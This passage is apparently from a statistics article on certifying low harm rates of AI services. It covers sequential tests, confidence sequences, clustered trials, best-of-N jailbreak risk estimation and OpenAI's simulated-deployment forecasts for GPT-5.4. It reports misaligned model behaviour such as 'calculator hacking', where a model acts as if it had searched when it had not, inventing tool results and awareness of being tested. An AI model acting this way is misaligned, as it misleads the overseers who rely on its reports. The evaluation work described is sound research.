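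The gap between the reference rate and the excluded rate also matters when judging someone else's certificate. One of Singh's robot examples has a reference rate of 22.5 percent, an excluded rate of 88 percent and a false-certification cap of 0.625 percent. With those settings, three clean episodes are enough for a certificate, and a system that produces the unwanted event in 57 percent of its episodes will eventually pass. The certificate is valid, but it only rules out a rate of 88 percent or more.

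### Why the cap on false certification holds

The proof takes two steps. Let r be the probability that the next session is harmful, given everything the auditor has seen so far. The expected value of the next multiplier is

r · p₀/q + (1 − r) · (1 − p₀)/(1 − q) = 1 − (r − q)(q − p₀)/[q(1 − q)].

When r equals q, the expected multiplier is exactly 1. In the example, the harmful outcome contributes 0.0001 × 0.5 and the harmless one contributes 0.99995, which add up to 1. When r is above q, it is below 1. So if the conditional harm probability never drops below the excluded rate, the ratio's expected next value never exceeds its current value. A process that has this property and never goes negative is a nonnegative supermartingale.

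For the second step, suppose the auditor stops when the ratio reaches 20 or after n sessions, whichever comes first. The ratio started at 1 and no step raises its expected value, so its expected value at the stop is at most 1. It is at least 20 in the runs that reached the boundary and at least 0 in all the others. Therefore

20 × P(the ratio reaches 20 within n sessions) ≤ 1,

and the probability is at most 5 percent. This holds for every n, so it also holds for a test with no time limit. The result is Ville's inequality. It leaves almost no slack in this case, because harmless sessions raise the ratio in tiny steps and it barely overshoots 20. At a constant rate of 1 in 10,000, an unlimited test certifies wrongly almost exactly 5 percent of the time.

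The ratio equals the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on every session being harmless, gaining 0.005 percent after a harmless session and losing half after a harmful one. At a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 the bet is fair, and above that rate the gambler loses money on average. In both cases, at most one such gambler in twenty would turn one dollar into twenty.

The proof doesn't require sessions to be independent. The probability r may depend on the past in any way, as when one user pastes the same prompt into fifty sessions, provided it stays at or above q. That condition can fail even when the month's average is at the threshold, because r can be far below it for weeks. Suppose all 100 harmful sessions of October fall in the last week and the auditor scores sessions as they arrive. The test certifies October on 2 October, wrongly, and the proof doesn't cover this case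 because r was zero when the auditor stopped. To certify the whole month, the auditor can wait until it is over and draw sessions at random, returning each one to the pool, so that r equals the month's harm rate at every draw. Singh stresses that a certificate does not constrain how a system behaves after inspection ends, and Xie (2026) adds in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that earlier guarantees may have to be rebuilt once behaviour changes.

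The proof requires each scored session to reveal its own harm, because r is the probability of a harm that the auditor records. Suppose the service is exactly at the threshold and the judge misses half of all harmful sessions. The recorded rate is then 1 in 20,000, the same as the reference rate, and an unlimited test is certain to certify the service. With the same judge, the zero-failure plan would falsely certify it 22 percent of the time. An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity can correct for the missed sessions by multiplying both p₀ and q by it. This correction fails when no single session reveals the harm, because the sensitivity is then zero.

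### Why repeated looks spoil a fixed-size bound

Recalculating the Clopper-Pearson bound as sessions come in, and certifying once it drops below the threshold, does not give an auditor the same freedom to stop, because each look adds another chance to certify wrongly. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 10,000 and the true rate is exactly that. The auditor looks after 29,956 sessions and certifies if there was no harm, which happens 5.0 percent of the time. Otherwise the auditor extends the sample to 47,437 sessions and certifies if there has been at most one harm, which adds 2.6 percentage points. A third look, at 62,956 sessions with at most two harms allowed, adds another 1.8, bringing the chance of wrongly certifying to 9.4 percent.

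Each of the three plans has a 5 percent chance of false certification if the auditor commits to it in advance. An auditor who tries them in turn has a 9.4 percent chance, and more looks raise the chance further. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, point out that someone who checks a conventional p-value continuously is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. An auditor who did this would eventually certify a service whose harm rate is at the threshold.

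*CELEUS* (2026), a paper on more efficient model evaluation, finds the same problem in recent AI methods. Some repeatedly update a confidence interval and stop when it is narrow enough, although the theory behind them doesn't cover that use.

### E-processes and confidence sequences

Wald's ratio is one example of an e-process. An e-process for a hypothesis starts at 1 and never goes negative, and if the hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the auditor stops. Every nonnegative supermartingale that starts at 1 is an e-process, and by Ville's argument, the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent if the hypothesis is true. An average of several e-processes, with weights fixed in advance, is also an e-process, so an auditor who is unsure which reference rate to use can average the e-processes for several rates.

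E-processes also lead to confidence sequences. A confidence sequence gives an interval for each sample size, and with a stated probability every one of these intervals contains the true rate. *CELEUS* describes the standard construction, in which the auditor tests each candidate rate separately and keeps those not yet rejected. The chance that the true rate is ever rejected is at most 5 percent, so the auditor may check the results as often as convenient and stop for any reason.

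*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a suitable e-process. To test whether a rate is at least u, the auditor bets a fraction λ of the current stake on each session. A harmless session multiplies the stake by 1 + λu and a harmful one by 1 − λ(1 − u). Nobody knows the best λ in advance, so Li and colleagues average the resulting stake over all values of λ from 0 to 1. Applied to the plain harm rate, this gives an upper bound of about 4.5/n after n clean sessions. The rule of three gives 3/n, but only for a sample size fixed in advance.

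The table shows how many sessions the example service needs under each method to get below 1 in 10,000:

| Harms recorded | Fixed-size plan that allows this many | Likelihood-ratio certificate | Confidence sequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 29,956 | 59,900 | 45,100 |
| 1 | 47,437 | 73,800 | 68,500 |
| 2 | 62,956 | 87,600 | 88,500 |
| 10 | 169,600 | 198,500 | 217,900 |

The confidence sequence does better than the likelihood-ratio certificate with few harms and worse with many, and it doesn't require a reference rate. Being able to stop at any time requires more sessions than the fixed-size plan, but the percentage increase shrinks as harms accumulate. At ten harms, the likelihood-ratio certificate needs only 17 percent more sessions.

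Li and colleagues built their method to bound a different quantity, the probability that the next session shows a new kind of failure. They assume developers can fix or plan for known failures, so the remaining danger comes from unknown ones. The probability of a new kind of failure falls as testing uncovers more of them, so the hypothesis that it exceeds the limit usually starts out true and becomes false during the test. The method reserves part of its stake for bets that start later, so that it doesn't lose everything while the hypothesis is still true. On records of real coding-agent sessions, it gave tighter bounds than a classical estimator, even when that estimator wasn't corrected for repeated looks. A low bound on this probability doesn't limit the total harm rate, because the probability excludes known failures, which may be frequent.

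Some confidence sequences are useless for rare harm. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how often a model's answers to a given prompt break a rule. It puts a margin of √[ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ)/(2n)] around the observed rate, where δ is the allowed chance of error. The procedure certifies when the whole interval is within the limit and rejects when the whole interval is above it. The margin depends only on n, so it is as wide for a rate near zero as for a rate near one half. With δ at 5 percent, the example service would need about 353 million clean sessions, or 29 years of traffic. (As printed, the margin is also slightly too narrow to hold for ever when the true rate is one half, although this makes no difference to rare events.)

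*CELEUS* has a similar limitation. It saves labels by choosing which items to score and using a cheaper model to estimate the rest, and it reached its target precision with 54 to 62 percent fewer scored items than earlier methods. Its interval covers the average over a fixed pool of items, and extending it to the population the pool was drawn from requires a correction that depends on the pool's size. For a pool of a million items, with half of a 5 percent error allowance assigned to the correction, the correction is about 0.15 percent, or fifteen times the example threshold. An auditor who certifies only October's sessions can skip the correction, because those sessions are the whole population.

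### Auditors who choose the next case

Many audits of AI systems involve only 10 to 50 cases, and the auditor picks each one based on the last result. Such a sample cannot be used to estimate an average harm rate because the auditor is deliberately looking for harm. Zhou and colleagues instead use it to test two opposed hypotheses.

The model's hypothesis is that no failure mode exists. A failure mode is a group that makes up at least a set share of inputs, such as 5 percent, and on which the system's average score is below a threshold. The auditor's hypothesis is that the search reaches a failure mode within a budget of m cases and stays on failing groups from then on. If the test rejects the model's hypothesis, the auditor has found a failure mode. If it rejects the auditor's hypothesis, the system has passed this audit.

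Both tests use likelihood ratios like Wald's and stop when the ratio reaches 20. Suppose the threshold is 85 percent accuracy and the auditor bets that the current group's accuracy is 50 percent. Each wrong answer multiplies the ratio by 0.50/0.15, or 3.3, so three wrong answers in a row raise it from 1 to 37 and end the test. Small audits can therefore detect large failures. The guarantee holds whatever the auditor chooses because, if the model meets the threshold, every group the auditor might pick has an accuracy of at least 85 percent.

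Passing a system takes longer. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, a valid test's chance of passing a system that deserves to pass is no higher than its permitted chance of passing one that doesn't. This is because the observations so far can't rule out that the auditor will find the failure mode on a later case within the budget. Their procedure therefore starts counting evidence for a pass only at case m.

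Zhou and colleagues tested the method on GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated right and wrong answers. They ran four versions of the simulation 100 times each. In three versions, accuracy in chemistry was below the 85 percent threshold, and in the fourth every subject was above it. The automated auditor could score up to 250 questions, and after each answer it retrained a small neural network to predict where the system was weak.

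The most powerful procedure adjusted its bet to the failure rate it was finding and kept part of its stake for bets that started later, much as Li and colleagues do. An auditor who knew from the start which group was weak needed only 15 to 25 questions. No method reported a failure mode where none existed. Auditors who fixed their sampling plan in advance did much worse and often passed systems with a real failure mode.

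Those passes were correct only in the sense that the weak auditors' searches had failed, and Zhou and colleagues warn against reading them as evidence that the system is safe. They also prove that if an auditor's search is certain to settle on a failure mode whenever one exists, passing becomes equivalent to having no failure mode as the budget grows. In practice, it is hard to show that a given auditor is that good, and they leave measuring auditor quality to future work.

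The second experiment used a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from hospital notes. Human experts had labelled 81 notes in 28 categories, and the model agreed with them 88 percent of the time. Agreement ranged from 58 to 100 percent by category, and 11 categories fell below the 83 percent threshold. The adaptive auditor was not given the model's accuracy in each category, but it soon concentrated on the weak ones. The same procedure was again the most powerful, apart from an auditor given the list of weak categories in advance.

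This kind of audit can quickly find a topic on which the chat service's model often fails, but it cannot replace a harm-rate certificate.

### A live test for a changed agent

*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies Wald's test when an operator wants to change a deployed agent, as operators often do, for example by adding a gate that refuses risky actions and lets the agent try something else. The operator has to show that the changed agent's harm rate will be below a ceiling. In the paper's "live test", the changed agent runs on new episodes and a checker records whether each one was harmful. The operator approves the change if the evidence reaches one of Wald's two boundaries and gives up if it reaches the other.

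Zhao and colleagues assume independent episodes and derive the same kind of lower bound as Singh on the test's average length. One of their gates had a live harm rate of 16.5 percent against a ceiling of 25 percent. With both error rates at 5 percent, the bound is about 126 episodes. The example service needs over a thousand times as many because its harm rate and ceiling are much smaller.

The paper's experiments based their decisions on fixed-size exact bounds, not the sequential version. Two gates each ran live on 7,200 tasks, and passing required at most 25 percent harm and at least 37 percent task success. The gate with 16.5 percent harm passed, and the one with 28.8 percent failed. The researchers then drew random subsets of the live runs to see how small the test could have been. Subsets of about 2,232 episodes per gate gave both correct decisions at least 90 percent of the time. The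 test needed far more than 126 episodes probably because the passing gate met the success requirement only narrowly, with a lower bound of 39.0 percent.

The researchers also reached both decisions with fewer live runs. The operator already had a log of 7,200 episodes without a gate, and for most of them the gate would have changed nothing. The log alone could not settle either decision because it did not record what the agent does after a refusal. The researchers therefore restored the agent's saved state at the first action the gate would have blocked and ran only the rest of the episode. This used about half as many agent calls as the 2,232-episode test and gave estimated harm rates of 15.8 and 27.9 percent, close to the live figures. In all four settings where they tried the method, the live harm rate was 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points higher than the estimate.

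## Repeated prompts and accounts as correlated trials

Anthropic's 2023 test of Claude 2 shows how grouped trials complicate a harm rate. Kaur uses it as an example of an unclear trial unit. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, and reported four harmful prompts but did not report how many responses were harmful.

Suppose Anthropic flagged a prompt whenever at least one of its five responses was harmful. The four flagged prompts then produced between 4 and 20 harmful responses, so the observed rate per response was between 0.24 and 1.22 percent. The margin of error is also unknown, because it depends on how many responses to each flagged prompt were harmful. If only one was, an auditor could reasonably treat the 1,640 responses as independent, and the interval would be about 0.07 to 0.62 percent. If all five were, the repeats added no information, and the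 interval would be the per-prompt one, 0.33 to 3.09 percent. A different flagging rule, such as one based on the average score, would widen the range further, because unflagged prompts could also have produced harmful responses.

Anthropic said in its announcement, *Claude 2*, that the model was twice as good as its predecessor at giving harmless responses on an internal set of harmful prompts. A ratio like this has the same problem if readers don't know whether it compares prompts or responses.

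### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly outcomes within a group resemble each other. The group might be the five responses to one prompt or all the sessions of one account. Score a harmful trial as 1 and a harmless one as 0, and let p be the overall harm rate. Then ρ is the covariance of two trials from the same group, divided by the variance of a single trial, p(1 − p). This is equivalent to

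P(second trial harmful | first trial harmful) = p + ρ(1 − p).

When ρ is 0, the two outcomes are independent, and when ρ is 1, they always agree. If harm is rare, ρ is almost exactly the chance that another session from the same account is harmful, given that one was. Even a ρ of 0.1 therefore means strong clustering when p is 1 in 10,000, because that chance is about 10 percent, or a thousand times the average rate.

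The earlier example assumed 200,000 accounts. Suppose instead that the service's million sessions come from 40,000 accounts with 25 sessions each, and that the auditor picks accounts at random and scores every session in them. An account with m sessions contributes m variances of p(1 − p) and m(m − 1) covariances of ρp(1 − p), so

Var(harmful sessions in one account) = m · p(1 − p) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

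The auditor picks accounts independently, so their variances add. For n sessions in total, the variance of the estimated harm rate is p(1 − p)/n, its value for independent sessions, multiplied by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With m = 25 sessions per account and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4. Multiplying the 29,956 clean sessions of the independent case by 3.4 gives about 102,000.

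The correction is unnecessary if the auditor draws single sessions at random from the whole month, as in the earlier certificates. This holds no matter how the harmful sessions are spread over accounts. Correlation matters when sessions enter the sample in groups, for example because the operator grants access one account at a time.

### The chance that a whole account is clean

The design effect corrects a variance, but a plan that allows no harm depends on something else, the probability that the entire sample is clean. The beta-binomial model gives that probability. It assumes that each account has its own harm probability θ, which varies between accounts according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. Given θ, the sessions of an account are independent. The two parameters of the distribution, α and β, fix both the average rate and the correlation:

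p = α/(α + β) and ρ = 1/(α + β + 1).

Averaging (1 − θ)ᵐ over the distribution gives the chance that all m sessions of an account are harmless:

P(no harm in m sessions) = [β/(α + β)] · [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] · … · [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)].

For ρ = 0.1, α + β must be 9, and with an average rate of 1 in 10,000, α is 0.0009. The product of the 25 factors, which is the probability that one account is clean, is 0.998767. A sample of k accounts is therefore clean with probability 0.998767 to the power k. Bringing that down to 5 percent or less takes 2,428 accounts, or 60,700 sessions.

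The same calculation for other correlations, again with 25 sessions per account and a threshold of 1 in 10,000, gives:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Clean sessions by the design effect | Clean sessions by the beta-binomial | Accounts in the beta-binomial sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 1.24 | 37,145 | 33,450 | 1,338 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 101,851 | 60,700 | 2,428 |
| 0.5 | 13 | 389,428 | 196,275 | 7,851 |
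| 1 | 25 | 748,900 | 748,900 | 29,956 |

The two methods differ in how they average the harmful sessions per account. At the threshold, an account has 0.0025 harmful sessions on average and a 0.123 percent chance of having any. Accounts with any harm therefore average about 2.03 harmful sessions (0.0025 / 0.00123). About half as many accounts have harmful sessions as would if each harmful session came from a different account, so the auditor needs about twice as many clean sessions.

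If you pick a harmful session at random, the design effect corresponds to the average number of harmful sessions in its account. The picked session counts as 1, and each of the other 24 has a 10 percent chance of being harmful, so the average is 3.4. Accounts with more harmful sessions are more likely to be picked. If one account has 1 harmful session and another has 9, the average per account is 5, but the average over harmful sessions is 8.2.

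The design effect is the right correction when estimating a rate from a sample with many harms, because an account with 9 harmful sessions shifts the estimate much more than an account with 1. Under the beta model, it is too cautious for a sample with no harms, because a single harmful session would have ruled out that result just as 9 would.

The 60,700 figure depends on the beta shape, so it isn't the safer number to rely on. Other shapes with the same average and correlation can require more clean sessions. Suppose about 1 account in 1,000 produces harm in 10 percent of its sessions and the others never do. The correlation is still 0.1, but the auditor now needs about 80,700 clean sessions. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an account's chance of showing harm is at least the square of its expected number of harmful sessions divided by the expected square of that number. This bound gives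 almost exactly the design-effect figure, so about 102,000 clean sessions are enough for any distribution of harm between accounts, provided ρ is no more than 0.1.

The value of ρ has to come from other data, because a clean sample cannot show whether harmful sessions cluster. An auditor without such data can assume ρ = 1. All 25 sessions of an account then agree, so the last 24 tell the auditor nothing, and only the number of accounts counts. The requirement of 29,956 clean accounts holds for every ρ, because an account's chance of showing some harm is never lower than the chance that one particular session is harmful. (With only 40,000 accounts in the service, this somewhat overstates the need. At ρ = 1 and a rate at the threshold, 4 of them would be harmful, and an auditor who never picks the same account twice would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one after 21,085 accounts.)

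### Repeated attempts on one prompt

Attackers who repeatedly try the same harmful prompt also produce correlated trials. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimate what share of a set of harmful prompts will draw at least one harmful answer within N attempts. (This is a different team from the one behind *Noisy but Valid*.) Their method, SABER, uses the beta-binomial model with each prompt as a group and each attempt as a trial. The formula above, with N in place of m, then gives the share of prompts that have not yet drawn a harmful answer. When N is large, that share shrinks in proportion to N to the power −α.

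SABER makes n attempts on each prompt, finds the α and β that best explain the counts, and extrapolates:

share(N) = 1 − [1 − share(n)] · (n/N)^α.

If 70 percent of prompts have drawn a harmful answer after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 88 percent. The percentage grows faster when α is larger, although one sentence in the paper mistakenly states the opposite.

Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the forecast on 159 HarmBench prompts with three attack methods, two models and two judges, twelve combinations in all. SABER used 100 attempts per prompt to predict the share at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. (The paper's introduction gives SABER's error as 1.25, but the abstract and results table give 1.66.) In one combination, the true share was 92.6 percent, and SABER predicted 89.4 percent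 and the simpler method 77.2 percent.

The simpler method estimates a success rate p for each prompt, computes 1 − (1 − p)^N, and averages the results. It handles prompts with no success in the first 100 attempts poorly, because it estimates their success rate as zero, which makes their result zero for any N. A prompt with a true success rate of 1 in 200 has a 61 percent chance of failing 100 times in a row, but a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

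Using a single average rate for every prompt causes an error in the opposite direction. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, which the paper uses in a simulation, the average success rate is 9.1 percent. At that rate, the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N predicts that 99.99 percent of prompts will draw a harmful answer within 100 attempts, while the beta model predicts 73.6 percent. The formula's figure is too high because some prompts are resistant, and repeated attempts on them mostly keep failing. The formula would be exact if every attempt used a newly chosen prompt, because the attempts would then be independent.

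When trials share prompts or accounts, the chance of finding no harm in n trials is higher than (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the average harm rate. An auditor who uses that formula will therefore overstate how strongly a clean result supports a low harm rate.

In their fits, Feng, Liu and colleagues report that common attack methods often give α below 1 and β below 2. Since ρ is 1/(α + β + 1), the correlation between attempts on one prompt is above 0.25. If this held for the Claude 2 test, the design effect for five responses per prompt would be above 2, and the 1,640 responses would be equivalent to fewer than 820 independent ones. Applying the same value to customers' accounts, where the users differ and most requests are harmless, would be unwise. An operator would have to estimate ρ for accounts from past sessions that a judge has labelled.

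Adding prompts reduces the uncertainty in the fit more reliably than adding attempts per prompt. The variance of the estimated α falls in inverse proportion to the number of prompts, while extra attempts per prompt bring diminishing returns. When the researchers used only 80 of the 159 prompts, the average error rose from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 prompts it rose to 2.9.

A certificate based on a SABER forecast would be only as good as the beta assumption. Some prompts may never succeed, which the basic model rules out, so the paper offers an extension that treats a fixed fraction of prompts this way. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried a version with this allowance on other data, but a single beta distribution still didn't fit, because some prompts succeeded almost every time and many others rarely. SABER's confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in α but not for a poor beta fit,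 and it treats the share measured at n attempts as exact.

### Standard intervals on grouped data

Many published evaluations use an interval based on the central limit theorem, the bell-curve approximation from the discussion of fixed-size tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the model's true accuracy. They simulated 80,000 test results of 3 to 100 questions each, drawing the true accuracy evenly from 0 to 100 percent. With 100 independent questions, the nominal 95 percent interval contained the true accuracy 92.5 percent of the time, and intervals from smaller tests contained it less often.

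Rare harm is a much harder case than their simulation. With a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a sample of 100 sessions contains no harmful sessions 99 percent of the time. The bell-curve interval has zero width for such a sample, so it would contain the true rate only about 1 percent of the time.

Bowyer and colleagues then simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text, with a beta distribution for the differences between groups. The usual correction is a clustered standard error, which widens the interval when results in the same group tend to depart from the average in the same direction. In small samples, neither the plain nor the clustered interval reached its stated coverage. In a clean sample, every result equals the average, so the clustered margin is also zero. The paper recommends a Bayesian model of the groups instead, which an auditor of rare harm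 could use only with a defensible prior for ρ.

Grouped designs are common in tests of agents. *ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) ran agents on 44 simulated office tasks, five times each, under 33 combinations of model and software. This left 7,224 trials after 36 runs failed for technical reasons. One task was never solved in about 165 trials across all 33 combinations, which is good reason to expect correlation between trials of the same task. Harmful actions are tested in 24 of the tasks, so each combination has about 120 safety trials. If an agent had caused no harm in these trials, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound on its harm rate would be 2.5 percent with 120 independent trials and 11.7 percent with 24 independent tasks. The true bound depends on ρ and could be anywhere between the two.

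Whether a study counts trials or distinct scenarios can decide whether it meets its own target. In *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, Leong (2026) preregistered a target of at most 10 percent for the upper bound on the rate of violations of a predicted pattern. There were no violations in 50 trials of one model and 62 of another, so counting by trial would have given upper bounds of about 7.1 and 5.8 percent. But the trials came from only 28 and 33 distinct scenarios, and counting by scenario gave 12.1 and 10.4 percent, so Leong reported that the target had not been met.

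### Sampling by account

An auditor of the chat service can avoid the problem by picking 29,956 accounts at random and scoring one random session from each. If accounts are of equal size, this is as good as drawing single sessions from the whole month, and ρ does not matter. This option needs the fewest sessions but requires access to many accounts. If ρ is 0.1 and the beta model holds, scoring five sessions per account reduces the number of accounts to about 7,200 but raises the total to about 36,000 sessions. Scoring all 25 sessions per account takes 2,428 accounts and 60,700 sessions. If privacy rules make access to an account cost as much as labelling ten sessions, scoring all 25 is the cheapest of the three options.

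Accounts differ in their number of sessions, so picking them with equal probability would give too little weight to heavy users. If 1 percent of accounts produced half the sessions, they would make up only about 1 percent of the sampled accounts. The auditor can correct this by picking accounts with probability proportional to their number of sessions.

Another option is to make the account the trial unit and count it as harmful if any of its sessions is harmful. Accounts picked at random are independent draws even if the sessions within each account are correlated, so the ordinary binomial formula applies. With a sample of 5,990 clean accounts, or 149,750 sessions, the auditor could certify that fewer than 1 account in 2,000 contains harm. The same sample would certify a session rate below 1 in 2,000, because the share of harmful sessions cannot exceed the share of harmful accounts when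 all accounts are the same size. To certify a session rate below 1 in 10,000 this way, the auditor would again need 29,956 accounts.

Sequential testing also works when each trial is a whole account. The auditor can adapt the bet of Li, Hays and colleagues by placing one bet per account and multiplying the stake by 1 + λ(u − h). Here u is the threshold, h is the harmful share of the account's sessions, and λ is the fraction of the stake at risk. If the true harm rate is at or above u, the stake cannot grow on average, so the supermartingale proof applies however correlated the sessions within an account are.

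With λ = 1, the test certifies the service after 29,959 clean accounts. An account with 1 harmful session in 25 reduces the stake by 4 percent, and it takes about 407 more clean accounts to recover the loss. An account in which all 25 sessions are harmful reduces the stake to almost zero, so an auditor who expects a few such accounts should choose a smaller λ in advance.

All methods that work with whole accounts or scenarios require the auditor to know which trials belong together. The grouping can be wrong even in a designed experiment. Leong found after the fact that a grid of 36 test scenarios contained only 12 distinct ones, because one setting that was supposed to vary had no effect. On a live service, one person can spread 25 sessions over 25 accounts. A random sample of single sessions still measures the session rate correctly, but an auditor who counts accounts would record that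 person as 25 independent customers.

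## OpenAI's simulated deployment of GPT-5.4

A developer deciding whether to release a model has no user sessions with it to sample, and a fixed set of test prompts may look nothing like what users will send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's solution, which is to take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next response, and use the share of bad responses to predict how often the new model will misbehave in use. The main test was on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026.

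### Replaying real conversations

The method has five steps:

1. OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message, which is called the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next response to each prefix, in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed before.
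4. The researchers fix a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, old or new. A grader is a model with written instructions for labelling a response, and the share of responses it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real responses, and the researchers compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven concern disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern misaligned behaviour, such as inventing a tool's results, and awareness of being tested. Each trial is a single response.

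Because the prefixes are a random sample of real traffic, the forecast avoids much of the mismatch between test prompts and real use, and the model sees fewer signs that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that when GPT-5.2 was asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled 5.4 percent of real conversations, 5.1 percent of simulated ones and almost 100 percent of traditional evaluations as tests.

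### Three predictions and their results

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses and the statistical tests for them. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026 and a second on 20 April, after improving the simulation. GPT-5.4 was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcome data until 21 April.

The results did not support the first hypothesis, that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The average comes from a likelihood score, which measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so errors in common behaviours affect it most. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127 cases per 100,000 responses, while GPT-5.2's rate was 268 and GPT-5.4's was 322. Without that category, the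 simulation would have had the better average.

The second hypothesis compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI already used this set for release decisions. The simulation did better in six of the nine categories where the two could be compared. The significance test goes through all 512 ways of assigning signs to the nine differences and counts those whose average is at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed one. There were 24, so p = 0.047. The researchers calculated this after correcting an error in the Challenging Prompts forecast that they found only after seeing the outcomes, so they advise against treating the result as confirmatory.

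The simulation was better at predicting the direction of change. Across three model releases, the real rate in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of them, while Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003 percent or more. The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found none.

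### The detection threshold as a sampling plan

The 0.003 percent figure comes from what is in effect an acceptance sampling plan. The team sampled about 700,000 items from GPT-5.4's live traffic and counted a new behaviour against the hypothesis only if it appeared at least 10 times. In the notation of the factory tables, n is about 700,000 and c is 9.

The team allowed a 5 percent chance of missing any behaviour at or above the threshold. They assumed that at most 10 new behaviours existed and gave each one a tenth of the allowance, or 0.5 percent. The 5 percent limit holds even if the behaviours are related, because the chance of at least one miss is never more than the sum of the separate chances.

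For rare events in a large sample, the Poisson distribution is a close approximation to the binomial and depends only on the expected count λ, which is the sample size times the rate:

P(fewer than 10) = e^(−λ) · (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ⁹/9!).

This equals 0.005 when λ is 20.0. The threshold is therefore 20.0/700,000, which is 0.00286 percent, or 1 in 35,000. The same formula gives the plan's operating characteristic curve:

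| True rate of a new behaviour | Expected count | Chance of fewer than 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 200,000 | 3.5 | 99.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 83.0% |
| 1 in 70,000 | 10 | 45.8% |
| 1 in 50,000 | 14 | 10.9% |
| 1 in 35,000 | 20 | 0.5% |

The assumed limit of 10 behaviours has little effect on the threshold. With 100 behaviours, each would get 0.05 percent, the expected count would have to be 23.7, and the threshold would rise only to about 1 in 29,500.

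The assumption about the audit matters far more. Williams and colleagues assume perfect recall, meaning the audit always finds a new behaviour that occurs at least 10 times in the sample. If the audit instead misses 1 percent of such behaviours, each behaviour at the threshold has a 1.5 percent chance of going undetected, and the bound on the chance of missing at least one of the ten rises from 5 to 15 percent. If it misses 10 percent, the bound exceeds 100 percent and so provides no guarantee.

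The evidence for the audit's recall is one success. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it detected "calculator hacking", a behaviour introduced by GPT-5.1 in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Even if we treat this as a random test of the audit, one success in one trial gives a 95 percent lower bound on recall of only 5 percent. The behaviour was also fairly easy to detect because it was relatively common.

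The threshold applies to each new behaviour separately. Ten behaviours just below it could together produce almost 286 bad responses per million, nearly three times the example service's limit, and the 20 known categories would add to that. Like the method of Li, Hays and colleagues, the plan addresses unknown failures and doesn't bound the total harm rate.

It also uses data from after the release. Only about 200,000 of the study's conversations were with GPT-5.2, the source of the prefixes. The same rule applied to a simulation of that size would give a threshold of 1 in 10,000. OpenAI says the lowest frequency its experiments could be expected to measure is 1 in 200,000 messages, or one case in a simulation of that size.

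### Errors that a sampling interval omits

Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the predicted and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of 2 to 5 of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the rates in the paper's table give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation, compared with 0.87 for simply assuming that nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

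The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. That prediction corresponds to about 3 cases in 200,000 simulated responses. The exact 95 percent interval for 3 cases has an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000, and the real rate was 8 times that limit.

The interval was so far off because it accounts only for random variation in which prefixes OpenAI drew. If the replay environment differs from the real product, every replay contains the same error. Drawing a hundred times as many prefixes would have given a much narrower interval around nearly the same wrong rate.

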